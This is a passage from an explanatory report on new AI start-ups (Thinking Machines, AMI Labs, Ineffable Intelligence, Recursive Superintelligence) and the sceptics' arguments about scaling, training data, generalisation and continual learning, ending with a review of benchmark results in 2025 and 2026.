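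The gap may be wider on harder work, since building a web application is fairly routine for a current model. Developers still use Chinese models despite the gap. 董's *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型* ("The first large AI model from OpenAI's former technology chief") cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, where Chinese models overtook American ones in total use in 2026. Developers who choose a model for each request probably care more about price than most customers do, so the data may overstate the Chinese share of the whole market.

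### Thinking Machines and models that customers can retrain

Thinking Machines also releases open weights. Mira Murati founded the company in February 2025 with other former OpenAI employees, and it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before it had a product. Kahn includes it among the start-up labs and writes that such labs share the mission of creating superintelligence, but the company says only that it wants to extend human will and judgment.

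Thinking Machines is betting that people will want to change a model's behaviour themselves. Customers can use its tool, Tinker, to fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on examples of their own work. *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the investment firm Bridgewater Associates has used Tinker to improve AI performance on financial tasks. Murati is also developing what she calls interaction models, which respond to pauses and interruptions as a person in conversation would.

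The company released Inkling, its first broad model, on 15 July 2026. Inkling works with text, images and audio, and can take in up to a million tokens at once. It has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion, about 4%, for each token. This design is called a mixture of experts. It divides much of the network into parts and sends each token through a few of them, so a very large model can answer with the computation of a much smaller one.

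Thinking Machines trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining compute is six times the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, which gives about 11 trillion trillion calculations for Inkling. Public estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are about twice as high. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown roughly fourfold a year, so Inkling was trained with far less compute than the leading models of 2026.

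The company wrote that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". According to the Financial Times, which 董 cites, Inkling's design drew on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and its later training used data generated by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Inkling was still behind some Chinese models, as well as those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

In a demonstration, Thinking Machines also had Inkling retrain itself never to use the letter "e", a restriction that a model cannot follow reliably from instructions alone. Inkling planned the training, wrote a test and a set of examples, ran the job on Tinker and loaded the new weights. The model carried out every step, but people had chosen the aim, and the retraining gave it no new ability.

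On 5 November Thinking Machines Lab introduced Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them at a time. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports a score of 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, far above the company's earlier models. That is half the score of GPT-6.2 Astra, although a small model should not be expected to match a company's best model. Meta's cheapest model scored 36 in the same week.

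Investors have been impressed despite these scores. In September, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* cited an unnamed person who said the company was seeking $1 billion or more at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) soon put the sum at $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of which would come from Nvidia.

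Mira Murati's start-up was still preparing its funding round in November, by which time a third of the team had left, according to Стаценко in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* ("Start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati prepares to raise $5 billion"). The round would have valued the company at $40 billion, more than triple its previous valuation, while it was losing several of its founders.

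### AMI Labs and the attempt to model the physical world

Yann LeCun helped create modern AI in the late 1980s with the convolutional neural network, a design that phone cameras and medical scanners still use. In November 2025, after 12 years at Meta, he told Zuckerberg he was leaving. He no longer believed in the method on which Meta was building its future. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) covers a conference talk in which LeCun argued that large language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence.

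LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), is based in Paris. He is executive chairman, and he chose Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the French health technology company Nabla, as chief executive. They first aimed to raise €500 million (about $586 million), according to Fortune (2025). In March 2026, less than three months after the company started, they raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new investment. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) lists Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office among the backers.

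AMI is building world models, which learn to predict how a possible action would change the current physical situation, rather than predicting text as language models do. A robot moving a full cup of coffee could use a world model to predict the results of several ways of lifting it, reject those that would spill the coffee, and carry out the best one. It could plan a long task by chaining these predictions together.

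LeCun's approach is to have the system predict a compressed description of a scene, which keeps what matters and drops details that can't be predicted, such as exactly how each leaf on a tree will move. In 2025 he and colleagues at Meta tested such a model on videos of physically impossible events, such as an object disappearing. The model's prediction errors rose when these events occurred, which suggests that it had learned some basic regularities of the physical world from ordinary video.

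According to the Singapore Economic Development Board, LeCun has said that AMI already has prototypes with "some level of common sense" and that its systems will be safer and more controllable than language models. There is some logic to the claim about control, because engineers could inspect a plan and forbid certain outcomes before the machine acts. But this control would depend on the machine's predictions being right and on someone having thought of the outcomes to forbid.

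AMI has not released a product. Michael Rabbat, its head of world models, told a conference in September that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Infants can recognise that a vanished object is strange, so AMI still has a very long way to go from its founder's published results to superintelligence.

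### Ineffable Intelligence and learning from experience alone

David Silver also thinks AI should learn from something other than human writing, but he wants it to learn by acting. His investors at the venture capital firm Sequoia describe the goal as a "superlearner" that would discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it would do so with "No pre-training. No imitation".

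Silver has good reason to believe in this method. He led the work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. AlphaGo was first trained on human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It beat the 2016 version by 100 games to none, which suggests that relying on human examples had limited the earlier program.

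Go suits this kind of learning unusually well, however, because a computer can play millions of games quickly and each has a clear winner. To discover a new drug by trial and error, a system would need a simulated world accurate enough to learn from and a score that rewarded real progress. If it began by acting at random, it would also almost never succeed, so it would get no useful feedback for a very long time. Other companies avoid much of this problem with pretraining, because a model trained on human work starts out getting some answers right.

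Several of Silver's new colleagues have faced this difficulty before. Kahn reports that Ineffable has hired six people as cofounders, three of whom worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first learned to imitate recordings of human games and only then improved through reinforcement learning. StarCraft is more complicated than Go but far simpler than the world, so learning about the world without any imitation will be a much harder test.

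One of those three, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable. In 2025 he was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, and Kahn infers that the company will try to automate some of its own research. Wojciech Czarnecki, who studied how groups of AI agents learn to compete and cooperate, will oversee the science team. Competition could solve part of the feedback problem, since an agent that plays against copies of itself always has an opponent about as strong as it is.

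Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Sequoia and Lightspeed led the seed round, the largest ever in Europe. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ineffable has not published any results.

### Recursive Superintelligence and AI that improves AI

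Recursive Superintelligence is trying to automate AI research. Richard Socher, its chief executive and a former head of AI research at Salesforce, summarized the argument to Amazon (2026) as "AI is code, and AI can code." The company's system proposes an idea for improving an AI model, writes the code, runs the experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. If the improvements also make the system a better researcher, each round should help the next.

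Socher's co-founders include Yuandong Tian, a former research director at Meta's FAIR laboratory. When the company announced its first $650 million in May 2026, it was four months old and had no product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). In July it agreed to pay Amazon's cloud business $410 million over several years for computing power. That is more than 60% of the $650 million, so the company is spending far more on experiments than on staff.

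Unlike AMI and Ineffable, Recursive has published results. Its system set records on three benchmarks, including the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. On one of the three, it beat the best result volunteers had achieved in two years of competition. It also did better than a group of people who were using AI to work on the same problem at the time.

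These are real discoveries about how to train models efficiently, made by a company with very few employees. But they come from the part of AI research that is easiest to automate. A speedrun takes minutes and produces one number, so a machine can try thousands of ideas and keep whatever works. Testing an idea on a frontier model can take weeks and cost millions of dollars, and many tricks that help small models do nothing for large ones. A faster way to train a small model also doesn't necessarily produce a better AI researcher, which the company needs for its improvements to compound.

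Recursive has more direct competition than AMI or Ineffable, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also trying to automate AI research. These companies have the best models for writing the code and the most computers for running the experiments. Recursive can offer its researchers more focus, and it may have better methods for searching through ideas.

### What investors are paying for

AMI, Ineffable and Recursive have together raised about $2.8 billion, a large sum for three companies without products. Meta expected to spend that much on capital roughly every week in 2026. Investors are therefore funding alternatives to the leading method, but still putting most of their money into that method.

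Google's venture capital arm, GV, explained its investment in Recursive by pointing to the S-curve that technologies often follow, with slow early progress, then rapid improvement, then a levelling off. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* credits pretraining with "unlocking massive capabilities" but says the industry should also explore separate curves. An investor might want a stake in a new approach even while believing that language models are still improving.

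Such a bet can make sense even if it will probably fail. If success would make Ineffable worth $1 trillion, a 0.5% chance of success is enough to justify a $5 billion valuation, ignoring the years of waiting and the dilution of the first investors' stake by new shares. The high valuations of these labs are therefore weak evidence that their investors expect them to reach superintelligence.

Some backers also gain whichever method works. Nvidia has invested in AMI, Recursive and Safe Superintelligence, which all need chips. Google owns DeepMind, rents computers to Ineffable and has a stake in Recursive through GV. Amazon's cloud business earns money from Recursive's experiments whether or not they succeed.

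None of the three start-ups has yet produced a general model that anyone can compare with Claude, GPT or Gemini, partly because they are all about a year old or younger. Tests written for language models would also be poorly suited to what AMI or Ineffable is building. The companies with the best public models all start with pretraining on human text, and have added reinforcement learning, groups of agents and automated research. They could probably add a start-up's discovery too, and test it on far more chips than the start-up could afford.

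## Why do sceptics say that new breakthroughs are needed?

Many AI researchers doubt that pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, the method behind the best public models, can produce even AGI. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

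The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and a fifth were students, so the result mostly reflects academic opinion. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Only 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI such as robots, so the 76% is probably a share of fewer than 475 people. They answered before March 2025, when reasoning models had been on the market for about six months. The question was about scaling, so someone who expected new ideas to produce AGI within five years could also have answered "very unlikely".

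The survey accompanied a report by 24 experienced researchers. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, these researchers said that current systems lack, among other things, long-term planning, continuous learning, a structured memory of past events and an understanding of cause and effect. A few well-known scientists have argued similar points in detail.

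### Diminishing returns from scale

The usual evidence for diminishing returns comes from researchers who wanted to make scaling work better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and recorded the loss of each, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over many tokens, the results fitted this formula:

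L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the model's loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on.
- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know which of several sensible words a writer will choose.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training.
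- A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from their results. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the two extra losses shrink.

Training takes roughly C = 6ND calculations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model (N) and more text (D). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best choice by replacing D with C/(6N) and finding the value of N that minimises the loss. The best N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), and the best D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). The extra losses from limited model size and limited text then both shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so halving them requires multiplying compute by 2^((α+β)/(αβ)).

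The published constants contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original charts and refitted the formula. The first team's fitting software had stopped too early, as one of its lead authors later confirmed. The old constants implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones give about 20, in line with the ratio the team had used.

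| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| αβ/(α+β) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built to test its conclusions, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its total loss is about 1.97, of which its limited size contributes 0.082 and its limited training 0.075. Halving both terms would take a model with about 515 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion training tokens, and would lower the total loss only to about 1.90. The probability that the model typically assigns to the right token would rise from 13.9% to 15.0%.

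Each halving is much more expensive than the one before. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar rises 50% a year and that spending grows 2.5-fold a year. At those rates, the 49-fold increase in compute needed for a halving takes about three years and costs roughly 15 times as much. A company that started with a $1 billion training run would need about $15 billion for the first halving and well over $200 billion for the second. Sceptics predict that each generation of models will cost far more than the last and improve on it less noticeably, until nobody is willing to pay for the next one.

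Supporters of scaling can reply that better algorithms reduce the cost. If these keep cutting the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the same halving takes under two years and costs only four or five times as much. Chinchilla is an example. It used the same compute as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, but was a quarter of the size and trained on four times as much text, and it scored over seven percentage points higher on a broad test of knowledge. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that this rebalancing of size and data cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 to 4, with the largest saving for the largest models. But a company can make that correction only once, so the reply depends on researchers finding further improvements.

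A falling loss also does not translate directly into ability. Most tokens in a text are easy to predict, such as the end of a common phrase, while a few, such as the result of a calculation, decide whether an answer is right. A small fall in the average loss could come from those few tokens. Long tasks magnify the resulting gains in accuracy. If one mistake ruins a 200-step task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task about 13% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds about 37% of the time.

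*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) also notes that loss can be an imperfect proxy for performance on tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists two ways the relationship can fail: some abilities emerge suddenly as models grow, and larger models do worse on some tasks. Neither sceptics nor optimists can therefore use a loss curve to tell how far away superintelligence is.

The formula is also only an approximation. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified version. On one set of training runs, its error in predicting the loss of bigger models was about a third of the original formula's, but it was hardly better for the most distant predictions. Neither version covers reinforcement learning or extra computation when a model answers, where companies have found much of their recent improvement. Meta's own results show diminishing returns from reinforcement learning too, as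 each equal gain required doubling the number of training steps.

### The limited supply of text

Hoffmann's team assumed that a developer can always find more text. Its models never ran out of training text, so they did not have to repeat any. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, the best split between model size and data would require about twice as much text each year, but the stock of good human writing grows far more slowly.

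Ilya Sutskever said at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because computers keep improving but there is only one internet to supply training text. He compared that text to a fossil fuel, which people can burn only once. He predicted that companies would have to look for progress elsewhere, perhaps in AI agents, synthetic data or more computation per answer.

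The shortage looks plausible. Thinking Machines trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens. Halving the reducible loss goes with a 6.7-fold increase in data, which would bring the total to about 300 trillion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the whole usable stock of public human text was about that size, though its range ran from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Developers can stretch the supply of training text by reusing it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes over the data worked almost as well as new text, and that further repetition soon stopped helping. Developers can also have models write new training data. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning, said in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) that synthetic data was "a big mistake". Javed, his former student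 and his co-founder at Oak Lab, explained that someone still has to decide which synthetic data is good. To teach a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, for example, a company would first have to hire experts who understood the problem well enough to simulate it.

Sonya Huang, one of the investors interviewing them, said that newer self-driving car companies had trained largely in simulation and then adjusted to real roads. Javed replied that engineers had to notice each mismatch with reality and correct the simulator by hand, and he wanted the agent to do that itself. His objection is strongest for physical and social skills. In mathematics and programming, a proof checker or a set of tests can separate good synthetic data from bad without a human judge, so developers can produce large amounts of it cheaply.

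In November 2025, Sutskever still thought the data was "very clearly finite", though he told Patel that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining. He had also read that companies were using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. That fits his prediction that they would look elsewhere, but a shortage of text does not necessarily mean they will run out of ways to improve.

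### Practising for the test

Sutskever's main argument in 2025 was that models generalise poorly, and that training them on more text would not necessarily fix this. He was puzzled that models could pass very hard tests and still fail at simple work. For example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the programmer points out the second bug, the model apologises and brings back the first, and it can alternate between the two indefinitely.

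Sutskever explained the puzzle by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises all the techniques. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel thought the second would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He thinks today's models are like the first student, but with even more practice, because companies collect every competition problem they can find and then generate variations.

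Reinforcement learning makes this kind of overpreparation likely. In pretraining, a company uses nearly all the text it can get, so it has few choices to make about data. In reinforcement learning, it has to choose which tasks to train on, and Sutskever suspects that researchers choose tasks inspired by the tests they want a new model to do well on. If skill on those tasks does not carry over to others, test scores will improve faster than practical usefulness.

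Sutskever supports the comparison with people by noting that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution might explain this, since animals have needed vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years and humans may be born with much of what driving requires. But mathematics and programming are too recent for the same explanation to apply. He concludes that people have some better general method of learning, and that engineers should be able to find it. He allows that neurons might do more computation than scientists think, which would make the task harder.

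Part of the answer may be what researchers call a value function, which estimates how well a task is going before it is finished. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. In simple reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before anyone grades the result, and training then applies that one score to every step. Sutskever thinks human emotions act like a value function, and mentioned a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still speak well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. But Sutskever also said that a value function would only make training faster, and that poor generalisation was the more basic problem.

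This is why he thinks AI is returning to an "age of research", like the one he dates to 2012–2020. Between 2020 and 2025, companies could get better models by scaling up a known recipe, which was a much safer investment than asking researchers to find something new. He accepts that 100 times more scale would make a difference but does not believe it would transform everything. By the corrected formula, 100 times the compute would still leave about 44% of the reducible loss.

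Patel suggested an easier solution in the interview. If a model trained on coding competitions lacks judgement about real software, companies could train it on a wider range of real work. He compared pretraining to the first student's 10,000 hours, except that the model gets the practice without extra effort. With enough variety, a model might seldom meet a task unlike anything in its training, so its weak generalisation would matter less. This would work best for common jobs, but superintelligence would also have to make discoveries that no one could have put in the training set.

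Sutton blames the training method. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he told Patel that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, finds a solution to the problems in the training data but has no built-in preference for one that will work on other problems. He thinks that when a model generalises well, it is because researchers kept changing the system until it did. Patel objected that models had once failed at basic sums and could now solve Mathematical Olympiad problems. Sutton answered that they have taken in so much text that nobody really knows what they had seen before. That is a fair warning, but it also makes his own claim hard to test on these models. He added that finding the only possible solution to a problem does not count as generalising. Patel then pointed out that coding models had learned to write better-organised programs, although many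 designs would meet the same specification. Sutton repeated that nothing in the algorithms makes a model generalise well, and suggested that people adjust it until it does.

Sutskever has not publicly abandoned his view that labs should find a better recipe before spending more on size. In July 2026 he said that Safe Superintelligence had research worth scaling up, which is consistent with that view.

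### Learning after release

Large language models normally stop learning when their developer releases them, because their weights then stay fixed. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that it made no sense to claim the expertise of a PhD for something that "doesn't learn at all anymore". An employee becomes useful over months by learning how a company works and what its clients like. The strongest form of the argument is that no amount of training in advance can replace this learning on the job, because the world contains too many particular situations. Sutton and Javed call this the "big world hypothesis".

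Companies have several reasons to keep the weights fixed. Millions of people share one copy of a model, and giving each a separate set of weights would be expensive. A model that changed after release would also no longer be the one the company had tested for safety. The deepest technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills when it learns new ones.

Forgetting happens because a network stores its knowledge across shared weights. Suppose a developer trains a model on one customer's accounting rules. Each update changes the weights to make the correct accounting answer more likely. Some of those weights also help the model write French or solve equations, and the update doesn't protect those skills unless the training data covers them too. Developers usually avoid this by mixing old material with the new, or by collecting a large batch of examples before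 they update. Javed gave the example of Cursor, a coding tool that learns from the pooled behaviour of many users. This works for the average user, but if someone wants to teach the model one unusual habit, their examples have to compete with everyone else's.

Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and proposes two changes:

- Each weight would have its own step size, which determines how far it moves in an update. The system would learn these sizes too. Most would be tiny, so a new example would change only the relevant parts of the network.
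- The network would keep adding new units with random weights and keep those that proved useful. Ordinary training starts with random weights and gradually uses up the variety they provide.

His group published the second idea, called continual backprop, in *Nature* in 2024. That work mainly addressed a related problem, in which networks lose the ability to learn anything new after long training. Protecting old knowledge depends more on the step sizes. Javed also said the methods would not work on an existing model, because a network has to learn its step sizes from the beginning. The claim that the problem is "totally curable" is still a prediction, and Oak Lab hopes to demonstrate the combination within a couple of years.

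Other researchers change the weights briefly while a model works on a task, a method known as test-time training. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), Akyürek and colleagues applied it to ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For each new puzzle, the system does the following:

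1. It sets aside one of the example pairs and treats it as a question, with the other pairs as examples.
2. It repeats this with each pair and makes further versions by rotating, reflecting or recolouring the grids.
3. It trains a small set of additional weights on these practice questions for a few steps.
4. It uses the changed model to answer the real question.
5. It discards the additional weights before the next puzzle.

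A model with 8 billion parameters solved 53% of the puzzles in a public test set this way, far more than it solved without the extra training. The fifth step prevents catastrophic forgetting, but it also means the system keeps nothing it learned from one puzzle when it starts the next.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), by Tandon and colleagues, applies the idea to long documents. As the model reads, it predicts the next token, compares its prediction with the text and updates some of its weights after each block. The researchers simulate this process during the original training so that the model starts with weights that learn well from new text. It can then store a compressed version of a long document in its weights instead of looking back at every earlier token. However, it is worse than an ordinary model at finding one exact detail, because compression loses such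 details. Neither method yet lets an AI accumulate years of job experience.

Some who reject the argument think larger temporary memories and written notes will be enough. Patel told Sutton that a model solving a mathematical problem can notice that its approach is failing and switch to another without changing its weights. Javed agrees that a system should keep some information in temporary memory, but thinks it must also be able to revise what it has learned. He cited people who lose their sense of where their limbs are and at first cannot walk, but learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. If notes can substitute for that kind of learning, companies may not need to solve continual learning to build very capable systems. Otherwise, models should keep falling behind people on jobs that depend on long experience, even if they do well in the first week.

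### Text without a world

Yann LeCun thinks language models lack a grounded understanding of the world. In an AFP interview carried by Fortune (2025), while still Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". He often compares a model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about two million bytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes. That is about as much as the text used to train the largest language models, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. Yet the child knows how to move around a room and pour a drink, and an AI trained only on text has no visual data about either.

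Most of what reaches a child's eyes is repetitive, so counting bytes overstates how much there is to learn. LeCun answers that repetition is useful, since a system can learn to predict only what has some regularity. Companies can also respond by training on images and video, as most already do. But the AAAI report argues in its chapter on embodied AI that watching is not enough, because a system that only observes learns which events go together and cannot test what causes what. LeCun's world models also face this problem insofar as they learn from video, and he plans to address it by having them predict the results of actions. The same chapter describes a body as sufficient for learning about causes but not strictly necessary.

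LeCun has also made a mathematical argument against models that produce one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of introducing an error the model cannot recover from, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1−e)^n. At an error rate of 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. This would rule out long reasoning. However, the argument assumes that the model cannot recover from mistakes. Reasoning models often detect a mistake and go back, and they can also find errors in a program by running tests. The formula still applies to errors that neither the model nor its tools can detect. LeCun has not changed his mind about language models since founding AMI Labs.

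Sutton shares LeCun's doubts about text but thinks the main thing language models lack is a goal. In his view, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and a model that predicts what a person would write does not have one. It also gets no feedback from the world on whether it said the right thing. It may guess reasonably what will happen, but it will not change its weights when something else happens, whereas a person who expects a door to open learns from finding it locked. Sutton therefore expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake those built on human writing. He sees this as another case of his 2019 "bitter lesson", that general methods which make good use of more computation eventually beat methods based on human knowledge.

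Patel had a strong counterexample in the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning. They evidently could pursue the goal of solving a problem. Sutton replied that in mathematics a system can calculate the consequences of each step, whereas in the physical world it has to discover them. This distinction explains why progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming, but it leaves open how much of science and business a machine could handle by calculation and simulation.

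Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how people learn. Sutton said that infants wave their hands, move their eyes and see what happens, without anyone showing them how to move each muscle. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on seal hunting in the Arctic. Nobody could work out all the steps alone, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, so each generation first has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the example but called imitation "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". However, imitation is a large part of what separates people from squirrels, and superintelligence is supposed to exceed people.

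A few days later, Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that imitation and reinforcement learning are more alike than Sutton allows, because predicting a token is like a very short trial with an immediate result. He said human text gives a model enough skill to succeed at some tasks, after which it can learn from experience. He accepted the comparison with fossil fuels but pointed out that using them had not led civilisation to a dead end. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that learn in the way Sutton describes, so the companies' approach could still work even if Sutton is right about the final method.

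Sutton sounded somewhat more conciliatory in 2026. He told Sequoia Capital that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, and that prior knowledge and new learning "should be friends". Javed said companies could do as much pretraining as they liked, as long as the model kept learning afterwards. But Sutton still thought text would eventually hold the field back, and he said no one had built a system that learned a model of the world and then planned with it. DeepMind's MuZero has done this for board games and Atari games. Javed's narrower claim is more accurate. He said no system yet does this with abstract concepts it has discovered for itself, such as taking a flight to another city.

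### Unreliable reasoning

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that neural networks have trouble learning rules that apply to every case. A pocket calculator multiplies large and small numbers by the same procedure, but a network that has learned from examples may do well with numbers like those it has seen and fail with longer ones, even if it can recite the procedure. Marcus predicted that larger networks would continue to make such errors, and he wants developers to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules.

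Many researchers share at least part of this view. In the AAAI survey, 62% of respondents estimated that human-level reasoning would require a system that was at least half symbolic. The report distinguishes plausible reasoning, which often gives the right answer, from formal reasoning, which guarantees it. But only 37% of respondents thought that reasoning must guarantee correctness, a standard that people don't meet either.

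In June 2025, Marcus found support in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy versions, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and all the models failed completely beyond a certain difficulty. Just before that point, the reasoning models also started to reason for less time, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. Giving them the correct procedure hardly helped.

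The last result fits Marcus's argument best, since following a known procedure should be much easier than discovering one. But the study had flaws. Alex Lawsen pointed out in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), that some versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution, and the researchers had marked models as failing when they didn't solve them. He also objected that the researchers had asked models to write out every move. A tower of n discs needs at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 discs require 32,767, more than the models had room to write. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that would produce the moves, several models wrote a correct one. He later said that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but he was right that some of the puzzles had no solution.

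Lack of room cannot explain all the failures, because the models in the study also failed with ten discs, which need 1,023 moves and would have fitted. Small slips could explain more of them. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would finish a seven-disc puzzle about 88% of the time but a ten-disc puzzle only about 36% of the time. The apparent sudden loss of reasoning may partly be a steady error rate on a task that roughly doubles in length with each disc, although the answer is still wrong for someone who needs a reliable result.

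Lawsen's models wrote programs, and a model that writes code and runs it combines a neural network with a system that follows explicit rules. In July 2025 Marcus argued that the success of models using such tools vindicated the hybrid systems he had recommended. He has therefore kept his position, but companies can now accommodate it more easily. They can keep training large networks and give them calculators, programming languages and proof checkers, which is a much smaller change than the new kind of AI that Sutton and LeCun are asking for.

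## How have the sceptics' objections fared against results from 2025 and 2026?

AI systems have done several things that sceptics expected current methods to fail at, mostly in mathematics and puzzle-solving. Some objections still stand, and a few have not been properly tested.

| Objection | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models fail on problems unlike their training examples | Refuted for small, self-contained puzzles; open elsewhere |
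| Errors accumulate and ruin long reasoning | Refuted, at least where a model can check its work |
| Models cannot make original discoveries | Refuted in mathematics and theoretical computer science |
| Models guess when they do not know | Supported for some leading models but not others |
| Models excel mainly where software can check the answer | Supported |
| Models do not learn lastingly after release | Supported, but its importance is open |
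| Diminishing returns from pretraining will stall progress | No stall so far; open for the future |
| Text cannot teach a model about the physical world | Open |

### Unfamiliar puzzles

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC puzzles, tries to measure how well a system handles problems it has not practised. Its second test, ARC-AGI-2, uses coloured grids like the first but combines several rules in one puzzle. People need no training for it. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public solved each puzzle, out of no more than ten people who attempted it.

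Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the test's puzzles in May 2025. ARC Prize found that by December the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, describes refinement loops as a central theme of the 2025 competition. In these loops, a system proposes an answer, gets feedback on it and tries again. The method suits the puzzles because a system can check a proposed rule against the examples and reject many wrong ideas by itself.

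ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game responds and plan how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so trying everything at random earns little. Frontier models scored under 1% at launch.

| Test | Earlier result | Result in November 2026 |
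|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
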